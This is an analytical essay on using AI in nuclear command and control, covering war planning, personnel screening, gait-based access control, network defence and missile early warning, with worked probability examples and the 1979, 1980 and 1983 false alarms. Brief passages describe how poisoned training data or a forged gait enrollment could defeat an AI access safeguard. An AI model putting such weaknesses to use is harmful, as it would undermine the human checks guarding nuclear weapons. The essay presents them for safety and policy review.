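Planners have more time than anyone in a crisis. One of Lin's examples is finding the best flight path for a cruise missile, which is partly a matter of arithmetic. Planners can divide a route into short legs and estimate the missile's chance of surviving each one. If the risks are independent, its chance of arriving is the product:

chance of arrival = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

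Software then looks for the route with the highest product among those the missile has enough fuel to fly. Ten legs at 98 percent each give a survival chance of about 82 percent. If one leg passes an air defense battery that is missing from the data, where the missile's true chance is 50 percent, the real figure for the route is about 42 percent, but the plan would still show 82.

The search makes this kind of error more likely. The software compares thousands of routes and picks the one that looks safest, but some look safe only because nobody has recorded the battery beside them. A more thorough search finds more of these routes, along with more that really are safe. Planners could test the chosen route against intelligence that the software hadn't used. They could also add imaginary batteries to the map and prefer a route that remained fairly safe wherever they put them.

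Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of Strategic Command, and the head of US Transportation Command said their teams increasingly used AI to speed up route planning and asset management, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes*, a Spanish version of a DefenseScoop interview. Most of the examples in the interview concern moving forces and supplies, including predictions of weather and sea conditions. They don't show that AI has helped write a nuclear strike option.

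Selecting targets involves more judgment than choosing routes. Planners have to establish what a building is, what destroying it would achieve, and what else the explosion would destroy. Michael told DefenseScoop that people still develop target lists "independent of AI", but that AI could help choose the best time for a strike based on the weather and the position of friendly forces. He was discussing military operations in general. For nuclear weapons, choosing the time also requires judgment, because the wind determines where much of the fallout lands.

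Lin rates planning as low-stakes, but the specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop put planning and targeting among the higher-risk uses. They said AI would need large amounts of factual, rather than theoretical, data on forces, geography and threats. The workshop didn't discuss targeting in much depth, so its rating is more an informed opinion than a finding, though it is consistent with how planning errors work.

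Nuclear planners can't learn which routes are bad by using them, as a delivery company can, because nobody carries out their plans. They have to find errors by review, and repeated reviews help only if they are reasonably independent. If each yearly review had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a mistake, about 3 percent of mistakes would survive five years. But if every reviewer consulted the same faulty database, a mistake could survive all five reviews, and the plan could look more trustworthy after each one.

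A similar error occurred without AI in May 1999, when an American bomber in a conventional war struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had identified the wrong building. Several checks failed to catch the mistake because the databases still listed the embassy at its old address. AI that drew on those databases would probably have repeated the error and could have done so for many targets at once.

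One can defend Lin's rating because a mistake in a plan doesn't start a war. A president still has to choose the plan, and probably never will. A false warning of attack is worse in this respect because it can create the reason for a launch. But a planning error can make a nuclear war larger. A president might choose what he believed was a limited strike on an air base, unaware that the planners had missed a command bunker next to it. The enemy could mistake the strike for an attempt to kill its leaders and respond with its full arsenal. An inflated estimate of success could also make a president more willing to choose the strike.

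Planning would be better described as high-stakes work with a long time for review. Having that time is still much better than having to judge options proposed by software in the middle of a crisis, and it leaves room for AI. Software that plans routes seems acceptable if planners can test its results against separate data. AI could do more good by looking for old mistakes in the target list than by proposing new targets. A program could compare every target in the existing plans with recent satellite photographs and flag those that seemed to have changed. An analyst would need perhaps an hour to check a false flag. A missed change would leave the plan no worse than before, as long as planners kept reviewing the targets the program hadn't flagged.

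## Screening people and guarding access to weapons

A reliable missile officer may lose her job if software wrongly flags her, whereas a wrongly flagged target in a war plan only takes an hour of an analyst's time. Militaries still have good reason to want help judging people, because an insider who means harm is already past many of the locks and guards. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* uses access control as its main example of how AI could strengthen human control. Lin suggests that AI could help commanders notice people who should no longer have access, and help guards verify the identity of anyone trying to enter.

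### The Personnel Reliability Program

The US military decides who may work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program, under rules set out in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022). People in "critical" positions, such as missile crews, bomber pilots and the staff who handle the codes that authenticate a launch order, typically have both access and technical knowledge. People in "controlled" positions, such as crane operators and many guards, mostly have access without that knowledge. A cook at a base with nuclear weapons needs no certification. The Air Force puts its security forces in a parallel program, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024). The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* does a similar job at the sites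 where contractors research, build and dismantle nuclear materials.

Before anyone starts work, a certifying official reads the candidate's background investigation and personnel file, takes medical advice and conducts an interview. The manual lists nine kinds of concern: personal conduct, mental health, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment or assault, security violations and misuse of computers. A few findings disqualify a person automatically, such as selling illegal drugs, ever having used a drug that can cause flashbacks, or losing a security clearance. Most call for judgment. Unpaid debts, for example, count against a candidate, but less so if they came from a divorce or a medical emergency. Unexplained wealth is also a concern, since somebody might be paying the candidate for secrets.

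Evaluation continues after certification. Supervisors watch for changes in behavior, and staff must report their own problems and those of their colleagues and let officials see certain medical, police, employment and credit records. Everyone takes drug tests, and people in designated command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). In one year, a single airman might generate two prescriptions, an online counseling session, a late loan payment and a worried remark from a roommate. Somebody has to review all of this information, even though it usually turns out not to matter.

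The program covered 12,000 airmen in 2012 and took nearly 38,000 hours of work at their bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is only about three hours per person for all these records, but the Air Force already found it a burden. Major General Garrett Harencak, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Staff, called the program "overly bureaucratic" in the magazine's *A Healthy Crew*, and the service later simplified its rules. Lin proposes that AI read the incoming information and flag items of concern for a person to review.

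### Ten unreliable people among ten thousand

Some screening needs no machine learning, since a simple rule can alert an official whenever a police database records an arrest. A machine-learning program would look for combinations, such as new debts together with missed appointments and visits to the base at odd hours, and give each person a score. Lin cites a 2019 report that AI was already helping to evaluate 1.1 million holders of security clearances, but he gives no error rates.

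A hypothetical example shows why error rates matter so much. Suppose a nuclear force has 10,000 staff, 10 of them unreliable, and a program flags 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Reliable | About 500 | About 9,490 | 9,990 |

The share of flags that are correct is then:

9 ÷ (9 + 500) ≈ 1.8 percent

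The program catches nine out of ten unreliable people, but more than 98 percent of the people it flags are reliable. Reliable people outnumber unreliable ones by about a thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half its flags to be correct, the program would have to flag only about one in 1,100 reliable people.

It could still be useful, because officials would find nine of the ten unreliable people by reading 509 files instead of 10,000. A flagged person is about 18 times as likely to be unreliable as the average member of staff, which is a good reason to read their file. But 500 of the 509 people flagged would be reliable, so a flag is a very poor reason to suspend someone.

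Officials' ability to handle the flags depends partly on how often the program runs. If each review took four hours, one screening a year would need about 2,000 hours. This would be manageable, since the Air Force's 2012 workload, scaled to 10,000 people, was about 32,000 hours. Monthly screening would need about 24,000 hours. If the errors fell on different people at random each month, 46 percent of reliable staff would receive at least one false flag within a year. In practice, the program would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, because the information that caused a false flag in January would still be in their records in February. Fewer staff would then be falsely flagged, but each of them would face more reviews.

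Reviewers would face long runs of false flags. One who cleared every file without opening it would be right 98 percent of the time, and after a few hundred harmless cases many reviewers might come close to doing that. Others might err toward caution, for fear of clearing someone who later does something terrible. If they wrongly upheld one false flag in twenty, about 25 reliable people would lose their positions, compared with at most nine unreliable ones. Commanders could test for careless clearing by adding realistic invented cases to the files and counting how many the reviewers caught.

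An unreliable person whom the program missed could be more dangerous than before. The manual relies heavily on supervisors and colleagues to notice trouble. If they came to assume that the software would catch it, they would watch him less closely, and he would also have a clean record.

### What the program would learn from

Training such software would be difficult because there are very few examples of an insider misusing a nuclear weapon, which is what commanders fear most. Engineers would probably have to use past removals from nuclear duty instead. But people lose certification for many reasons, including a drinking problem, an unpaid debt or a commander's loss of confidence, and few of them would have sabotaged a missile. The software would therefore learn to predict whom commanders would remove. If past commanders had been harder on staff who sought counseling, the software would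 learn to do the same to everyone it screened.

The Department of Defense already has procedures that protect people from some mistakes. Only the certifying official can suspend someone, at first for up to three months. An official who revokes a certification must give the reasons in writing within 15 working days, and a second official reviews the case. A score from the software would not be much of a reason, so the software should point to particular records, such as an arrest report or a failed drug test, that the official can check and the person can answer.

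Some existing rules would need rewriting, though. Any suspected suicidal behavior now leads to suspension until a mental health assessment. That seems sensible when the suspicion comes from a friend or a doctor, but less clearly so when it comes from a program that has detected a new prescription and a change in working hours. Unless the rules address such cases, a statistical guess could trigger a compulsory suspension over which the official has no discretion.

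The manual also limits who can learn personal information. A victim of sexual assault can choose to report it confidentially. If the assault affects her duties, a medical officer can have the certifying official suspend her without telling the official why. Software that combined medical appointments, leave and work records might reveal the reason, even if nobody intended to use it that way.

The Department of the Air Force manual says that removal is not a punishment and that commanders may not use the program just to avoid risk. Staff might not see it that way if software scored them all year. An airman who thought that counseling would raise his risk score might stop going, or stop reporting it. Commanders would then lose information about grief, exhaustion and family trouble that no database contains. The software could do well on its test data while the screening as a whole got worse.

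AI that sorts records for people to read may still be acceptable. It meets several of Lin's six tests, since reviewers normally have time and can go back to reading files by hand. Reviewers can also check an arrest against a police report, but they have no way to check today whether someone will be reliable next year. It seems reasonable to start with software that finds and organizes records, and to be much more reluctant about software that scores people.

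### Recognizing people by how they walk

Screening determines who goes on the list of authorized people. A guard or lock then has to confirm that the person at the door is on that list, a step called authentication. Someone can steal a badge or overhear a code, so Lin suggests also checking patterns of behavior, such as a person's gait.

To enroll an officer, engineers would film her walking on several days and take measurements from the films, perhaps including the length of her stride and the swing of her arms. At the entrance, a camera would take the same measurements. Software would calculate how similar they were to the stored ones and open the door if the similarity exceeded a threshold.

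Nobody walks exactly the same way twice, so the choice of threshold matters. A low threshold lets in more impostors who happen to walk like the officer or have practiced doing so. A high one keeps more of them out but also locks her out more often, for example when she has a sprained ankle. Better cameras and more training data could reduce both errors. In any given system, however, the conflict between "always" and "never" remains, because moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

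How strict the software's threshold should be depends on the door. If it shuts a technician out of a weapons store on an ordinary day, she can wait for a guard to check her papers, so a strict threshold does little harm. A bomber crew trying to reach its aircraft during an alert can't wait long. The crew may also be badly frightened and running in heavy equipment, unlike anyone the engineers filmed, so the software would be least accurate when a lockout would do the most harm.

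A crew therefore needs another way in for members who fail the gait test, but an impostor could fake a limp, fail the test and show a stolen badge to a hurried guard. Gait recognition would be safer as an extra check than as a lock. The badge and code would still open the door, and a gait mismatch would alert a second guard to look more closely.

Gait recognition also can't detect intentions, so an authorized officer planning sabotage would pass the check. Only screening and the rule that sensitive tasks require two people protect against such an officer.

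Suppose the two systems were connected, so that a flag in someone's records immediately removed him from the entry list. With the invented figures above, that would shut out 5 percent of reliable staff. If missile officers worked in pairs and the errors were independent, nearly 10 percent of pairs would lose at least one member. A faulty software update or an enemy who planted false arrest reports could lock out far more people. Having the certifying official read the file and decide on each suspension prevents this.

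### Protecting networks and parts

Computers that carry warnings and orders need guarding as well, and Scharre and Depp report that work on AI for this is under way.

Older security software compares files and network traffic with a list of known attacks, so it tends to miss new ones. A machine-learning detector is trained on normal activity and flags departures from it, such as a maintenance computer that suddenly contacts a message server at three in the morning. This method suits military networks with regular schedules, but the false alarms add up here too. A detector that checked a million connections a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would raise a hundred false alarms daily. It would probably raise more in a crisis, when commanders open backup links and send messages they never send in peacetime.

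The danger also depends on what the software is allowed to do when it detects a possible intrusion. An intruder can move through a network in minutes, so there is reason to let the software disconnect an infected computer at once. Wrongly disconnecting an office computer would interrupt somebody's work for an afternoon. The same error on a link that carries launch orders could cut off an uninfected command post just as commanders needed it, and they might take the silence for an enemy attack. It would be safer to let the software disconnect office computers but require an operator's approval before it disconnects links that carry orders or warnings, unless a tested backup takes over automatically.

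AI could do more good with less risk by searching a program for flaws before engineers install it. The engineers could confirm each reported flaw by making the program fail on a test machine, and a false report would waste only their time. They would have to guard the list of flaws they hadn't yet repaired, since an attacker who obtained it would know where to start.

McDonnell and colleagues suggest several ways AI could improve nuclear surety. It could monitor supply chains for a compromised chip in a security checkpoint or a badly calibrated fuse. It could simulate how a weapon would respond to lightning, a vehicle crash or a nearby explosion. Designers could use the results to improve the coded locks and other features that must distinguish such accidents from a real order. Robots could patrol storage sites, and software could look for unusual activity there.

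The supply chain idea seems the strongest of these, because an engineer can examine a suspicious part. Simulated accidents are harder to check because real accidents involving nuclear weapons are rare, and a model could be wrong about a combination of fire and impact that nobody has tested. McDonnell and colleagues present these uses as opportunities and don't measure how much safer the weapons would be. They also warn that the same tools could increase nuclear risk through poor data, lost skills and misplaced trust.

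### When a safeguard becomes a weakness

This could happen if people stop doing the job the software was meant to help with. McDonnell and colleagues describe guards who come to trust an AI that controls access to a weapons store, so that when it fails, intruders get in. Suppose a guard working alone misses one impostor in 100, and a camera system misses one in 50. If impostors have to fool both, and the guard's mistakes are independent of the camera's, one in 5,000 gets in. But if the guard admits everyone the camera accepts, one in 50 gets in, twice the rate for the guard alone. These numbers are invented, but security would be worse than with no camera whenever the camera was less reliable than the guard it replaced.

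An enemy could also attack the safeguard. McDonnell and colleagues warn that poisoned training data in a security system could enable unauthorized use. An attacker who doesn't understand the model might still gain access by adding his own gait to the stored patterns under an officer's name, because the camera would then identify him as that officer.

The screening system might be the most attractive target. To work well, it would have to combine records of the debts, drinking problems, affairs and illnesses of everyone who handles nuclear weapons. The manual treats several of these as concerns partly because they leave people open to blackmail, so the combined records would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service choosing whom to approach. Many of these records are now kept in separate offices, which is inefficient but means that a single theft reveals less.

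An AI safeguard is more likely to help if it adds a check without replacing one, can't remove or admit anyone by itself, and uses different data from the other checks. Even then, each extra check could stop an authorized crew.

Someone outside the program office should check whether a safeguard meets these conditions. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Isabelle Williams, Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) calls for fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Williams argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment remains central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She thinks all three assumptions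 may fail with AI.

All three would matter at the door of a weapons store. A review team could try to enter by copying someone else's gait, alter a few stored patterns to see whether anyone noticed, and check whether tired guards still looked at faces. It could also send a real crew to the door in full equipment during a drill. Reviewers would have to repeat these tests whenever the supplier retrained the camera, rather than wait for the next periodic review. Finding the right team would be difficult because, as Williams writes, people who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

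## Early warning of an attack

A crew wrongly shut out of a weapons store by a camera can call a guard, but if a warning system wrongly reports a missile attack, a few people have minutes to find the mistake before a president may have to decide whether to launch. The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment still predicts that early-warning sensors will be among the first parts of nuclear command to get more AI. The usual reason, which Agahi gives, is that satellites and radars may collect more data than analysts can process in a crisis.

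### From a rocket's heat to an assessment

A bright spot in an infrared satellite image could be a missile, a fire or sunlight on a cloud, so computers track it to check whether it moves like a rising rocket. From its path they estimate where the missile was launched and roughly where it is going. Once the engines burn out, the missile is much harder for the satellite to detect. Ground radars pick it up when it rises above their horizon and measure its path more exactly.

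Hruby and Miller write that in the United States, the radars' computers next tell different kinds of object apart and calculate launch and impact points, and trained staff make a final check. Analysts at NORAD then check whether the satellite report is genuine, whether radar supports it and whether the calculated path is right. If they decide the report is an error, the warning goes no further. In Russia, an automatic warning goes to the leadership while the duty officer reports on a separate channel, where he can argue that a suspected error should go no further.

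The American procedure relies on dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles to confirm an attack. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce the radar echo of a warhead. Radar can give false alarms for other reasons. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and set off a false report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. A sensor that detects rocket exhaust would not have picked up those echoes. Some nuclear powers have had only one kind of sensor. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that China relied entirely on ground-based sensors, although Russia had said it was helping China build a warning system.

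Software already does much of the work of detecting an attack. Rules-based programs identify a launch and its path and pass the result to people, who validate it (Mishra and Reiner, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025). Machine learning could clean up the signal from one sensor, combine data from several sensors, or declare that an attack is under way. These uses carry very different risks.

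### Cleaning, combining and declaring

On October 3, 1979, a warning radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive. Cleaning up the radar's signal might have prevented this false alarm. Radars detect satellites and debris all the time, so engineers have plenty of examples for training a program to distinguish them from missiles. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman, an American defense company, was developing such software for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, or detect when a sensor starts giving odd readings.

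In peacetime, engineers can test programs that distinguish missiles from debris, because the engineers usually find out afterward what an object was. The main danger is that a program classifies a real missile as debris. Marking doubtful tracks and leaving them on the screen would be safer than deleting them.

Combining sensors is harder to test. NORAD's Pathfinder program merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner. Previously the data stayed in separate systems, so NORAD couldn't see the whole picture. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for more ambitious software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026).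 The software would have to display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two, and give each alert a confidence score. Some alerts could go to analysts and others directly into automated command systems. The article doesn't describe this as a nuclear warning system, though software that identifies missile threats could later supply information to one.

Combining data is useful when each sensor provides only part of the information. A satellite may show where a missile was launched and a radar where it will land, and software can work out that both are tracking the same object. But a single confidence score can hide disagreement between sensors. If a satellite reports fifty missiles and the radar that should detect them reports none, it is crucial that an officer knows about the disagreement.

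Declaring an attack requires judging the purpose of the launches. A rising rocket might carry a satellite, a test warhead, conventional explosives or a nuclear weapon. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether one is a genuine threat. Hruby and Miller are more hopeful, and suggest that AI could distinguish nuclear from conventional missiles in real time. This might be possible for missile types that carry only nuclear warheads, but some types can carry either kind, and the heat of the exhaust doesn't show which kind a missile is carrying.

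### What a second alarm is worth

Real attacks are so rare that even an accurate sensor will produce mostly false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much to believe an alarm:

chance that an alarm is real = (A × D) ÷ [(A × D) + (1 − A) × F]

Here A is the chance of an attack on a given day, D is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and F is the chance of an alarm if there isn't one.

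All the figures below are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. Sensors never miss an attack, so D is 1. Each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand.

Suppose a real attack comes on one day in a million, and a sensor detects every attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Only about 0.1 percent of its alarms are then real. If two such sensors make errors independently, both give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. That is as rare as a real attack, so when both sensors give an alarm, it is real half the time.

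Now suppose both signals pass through the same software, and this makes the second sensor give a false alarm one time in ten when the first one does. A double false alarm then occurs once in 10,000 days, and only about 1 percent of double alarms are real.

| Alarm | How often it is false | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | Once in 1,000 days (about 3 years) | About 0.1% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | Once in 1,000,000 days (about 2,700 years) | About 50% |
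| Two sensors, shared software | Once in 10,000 days (about 27 years) | About 1% |

The officers on duty would see the same two alarms in the second and third cases. If they didn't know about the shared software, they would believe the warning about fifty times more than they should.

Better accuracy doesn't necessarily make up for this. Suppose new software cuts each sensor's false alarms tenfold, to one day in 10,000, but the second sensor still gives a false alarm on a tenth of the days when the first one does. An alarm from both sensors would then be real about 9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the older, less accurate sensors, whose errors were independent. Testing each sensor separately would show the improvement but miss the shared errors. It therefore matters whether the software for the satellites and the software for the radars come from different teams, use different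 training data and run on different computers. Software that combines the satellite and radar reports should also show each one separately.

By the same formula, a confidence score depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose a war has raised the chance of a nuclear attack to one in a thousand per day. With the shared software, a double alarm would now be real about 91 percent of the time, although the same sensor readings meant 1 percent in peacetime. A program that displays "91 percent" must have assumed some prior chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. Programmers would have built a political judgment into the score, and an officer with a few minutes to decide could easily mistake it for a measurement. It would be less misleading to display how much likelier the readings would be in an attack than without one, which is 10,000 times in this example, and let the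 people in the conference judge the prior chance of an attack. Even that number would depend on the estimated rate of false alarms, and the actual rate might rise in a war.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Robert Gates, a former White House staff member who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third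 call that other warning systems showed no launches.

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Press reports at the time said that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, and most accounts still say so, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls this a distortion.

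*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI responsible for combining all the sensor information would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains the data that the sensors would produce in a real attack, so someone or something has to look beyond that data to recognize it as a tape. Lin worries that the AI would have given national leaders false confidence.

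The logic is sound, but it doesn't quite fit what happened, because the sensors never reported an attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says the warning center contacted the radar sites and learned that they weren't detecting one. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that after six minutes, satellite data hadn't confirmed any missiles either. The false data entered the system somewhere between the sensors and the screens. Software that received only what the NORAD computer passed on would have wrongly indicated an attack, as Lin says. Software with its own connection to the radars might have detected that the screens showed over a thousand missiles and the radars none.

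Lin says in his slides that recognizing the tape as a simulation required knowledge from outside the nuclear command system, but the radar sites were part of that system. His argument holds if an AI gets all its data from the point where the simulation entered, or if the simulation feeds false signals into every sensor. The argument also shows that where engineers connect an AI can matter more than how intelligent it is.

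A simpler fault caused false alerts in June 1980. NORAD's computers routinely sent messages giving the number of missiles launched, which was normally "000". A faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to 2s, and Strategic Air Command received reports of 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines, but commanders called off further action because the sensors showed nothing unusual. A short program without any machine learning could have caught this error by comparing the numbers in the messages with the original sensor reports.

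In the best-known Soviet case, on the night of September 26, 1983, a satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the warning center near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later admitted that he hadn't been certain. He explained that a real first strike would hardly have started with five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, not rocket exhaust.

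AI might have helped more in 1983 than in 1979, when the false alarm did not come from a misleading image. A program trained on years of satellite images, including sunlit clouds at many angles, might have recognized the 1983 signal as reflected sunlight. But the training images might not have included the particular alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that caused the error, and the program could then have given Petrov a wrong answer with high confidence.

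Petrov's first reason, that a real attack would begin with more missiles, fits Bayes' rule. Suppose, for illustration, that only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms often show only a few. Seeing five then makes an attack much less likely. Petrov's assumption could have been wrong, because an enemy might fire a few missiles first to kill the leadership. The assumption came from his knowledge of strategy, and the sensors couldn't have supplied it. Someone could write it into software, but the software would then apply it to every alarm, including one raised by a small but real attack.

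People still disagree about how dangerous the American incidents were. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, warned him to expect more false alerts but said "human safeguards" ensured there was no chance of any irretrievable action. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* argues that a Senate committee's investigation debunks the claim that false warnings nearly led to war. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, is less reassured, because officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been worse. Wright notes that tensions were fairly low in November 1979 but rose sharply within months, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Either way, the alarms ended because people could compare the warning with another source. An AI that replaced the separate sources with a single assessment would remove the safeguard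 Brown relied on.

### Would an AI with wider information have noticed?

Lin states in his slides that AI can't fix the test-tape problem, because the necessary knowledge lay outside the nuclear command system. Someone might reply that this reason wouldn't apply to an AI with access to that knowledge. Besides the sensor data, the AI could have had NORAD's test schedule, a record of which programs were running on each computer, and reports on Soviet force movements. It might then have told the officers that the computer reporting the attack was running a simulation and that no radar was detecting a missile. This would have taken seconds instead of minutes.

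But wider information is often less clear than a test schedule. In 1979, Soviet forces at rest would have suggested a false alarm. During a war, they would be on alert, bombers would be in the air, and intelligence reports would be full of threats. All of that would fit either a real attack or a false alarm, so the extra information might make a mistaken program more confident. Extra sources also give an enemy more places to plant false information. Shanahan warns that AI in intelligence and other systems that feed into nuclear command may create false confidence in what leaders are told. If another AI had written some of the intelligence reports, the warning program might count one mistake several times.

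The 1979 problem had a simpler solution. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, new procedures afterward ensured that training tapes couldn't run on the main computer. Engineers could also label every simulated message so that live displays automatically reject it. These measures only deal with failures that somebody has thought of, so AI that looks for contradictions among the sources might still be useful. It would do the least harm if it could add a warning such as "a test is running on this computer" but could not cancel an alarm or declare one genuine. The Russian duty officer's separate channel works similarly, since he can dispute the automatic warning while the leaders still receive it.

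### Training on attacks that never happened

No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of one to train a program on. Engineers do have recordings of individual missile tests and satellite launches. Hruby and Miller explain that for new or rarely tested missiles, engineers would add simulated data from physical models of how the rocket burns. For an attack by hundreds of missiles, engineers would have to simulate almost everything, including the decoys, the jamming, and the loss of radars as the first warheads exploded. There is also little data on how warning systems fail.

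A simulation contains only what its designers thought of. If they assume that an enemy would fire all its missiles within five minutes, a program trained on the simulation will learn that pattern and do well on test attacks that the same designers wrote. Its score would show only that the program matches their assumptions, which might be wrong.

Training on simulations also makes the 1979 problem worse. Engineers would label each simulated attack "attack", since that is what they want the program to recognize. If someone later fed a realistic exercise into the live system by mistake, the exercise would look just like the training examples, and the program would label it an attack, as it was trained to do.

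Paul Scharre's main argument, in a debate reported by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, is that there is fortunately no training data for nuclear war. Self-driving cars have vast amounts of data from real roads and still sometimes drive into parked fire trucks. Scharre concludes that AI is "nowhere near reliable enough" for nuclear command, which can't tolerate failures. He particularly fears a system that is accurate throughout peacetime, so that its users stop questioning it, and then fails in a crisis unlike anything in its training.

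His claim that people can adapt to new conditions but AI cannot is now too strong, because models have become much better at unfamiliar puzzles. The point about testing is harder to answer. Twenty years without a false alarm would be about 7,300 days. By the usual statistical rule, that record would show with 95 percent confidence only that false alarms occur less often than once in about 2,400 days, and it would show almost nothing about how often they would occur in wartime. Human warning officers have no experience of a nuclear attack either, but people with different training and separate sources are less likely than many copies of one program to make the same mistake at the same time.

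Scharre's argument is also weaker for a program that separates debris from missiles, because the program has real data to learn from and engineers can measure its errors. The shortage of data is worst for a program that declares an attack, because it has no examples of one to learn from.

### How much time AI could save

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staff member, took the other side in the debate with Scharre. She argued that every minute spent working out what is happening leaves one less for deciding what to do. If AI can classify an object or calculate its path any faster, she said, the United States should use it. In its 2025 statement to Congress, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, Strategic Command similarly said it will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The CNA report by McDonnell and colleagues also listed giving leaders more time as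 one way AI could lower nuclear risk.

Hruby and Miller estimate that leaders would have about 15 minutes to decide how to respond to an attack by land-based missiles. They think AI that works with today's satellites and radars would probably make nuclear war less likely if states managed the risks of using it, because leaders would get more complete information sooner. This seems right when AI helps people discover quickly that an alarm is false, since nobody then has to decide how to respond.

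The time that AI could save is limited, though, because warning and attack assessment are "constrained by physics", as Lin says in his slides. No program can make a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. New sensors have added much more warning time than faster computing is likely to. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, and infrared satellites later gave 25 to 30. Better software could shorten the minutes that people spend comparing reports and relaying them by telephone, but cutting a display delay from five seconds to two would make little difference.

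AI could save much more time by announcing an attack before radar had confirmed it. Hruby and Miller suggest this for a launch from a site where satellites had already detected preparations. Leaders could start their discussions, and the system could correct the warning if radar data contradicted it. That would be reasonable if the early alert were used only to get advisers on the telephone, but much more dangerous if a president acted on it, because the extra minutes would come from not waiting for radar, the second kind of evidence.

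Hypersonic weapons, which fly fast and can maneuver, strengthen the case for AI. Ground radars detect them later than they detect ballistic missiles, and their maneuvers make their targets hard to predict. Tracking them may take dozens or even hundreds of new satellites, which would produce more data than people could sort in time. Hruby and Miller point out that an AI would predict the target better the longer it tracked the weapon, but waiting would leave leaders less time to act. There is also little flight data for training. If the warning relied only on satellites, designers could still try to preserve dual phenomenology by using different types of sensor in space. The Bayes example suggests that they would also need to keep the sensors' software separate.

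History mostly suggests that people don't have time to review AI output when the warning is of a missile, although according to Lin's table they do have time in situation monitoring. After the false alarm from Mount Hebo, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, at four in the morning. He thought the missile would strike in four or five minutes and wondered what to do in that time, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

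The experience of 1979 and 1980 supports Lin's answer, since people found the mistakes in time. They could do so because they could put a simple question to another source. An officer can telephone a radar site within a minute, but nobody can work out that quickly why a neural network has combined 300 sources into a warning. Hruby and Miller concede that a person might find it hard to notice an error in the AI's results, or to produce an independent assessment fast enough. The table's "yes" is therefore right when engineers have months to test a program that filters debris, but wrong for a combined warning of attack, unless the separate sensor reports remain on the screen and someone has the job of checking them.

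### Saltini's moratorium

In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, Alice Saltini proposes that states keep neural networks out of critical nuclear command systems for now. She imagines a war over Taiwan in 2029. An American warning system that correctly detected every test launch reports a barrage of missiles from Chinese submarines, and there is no time for further checks. The United States retaliates, but the missiles never existed. Afterward nobody can establish why the system was wrong, though some blame a submarine drill combined with unusual weather.

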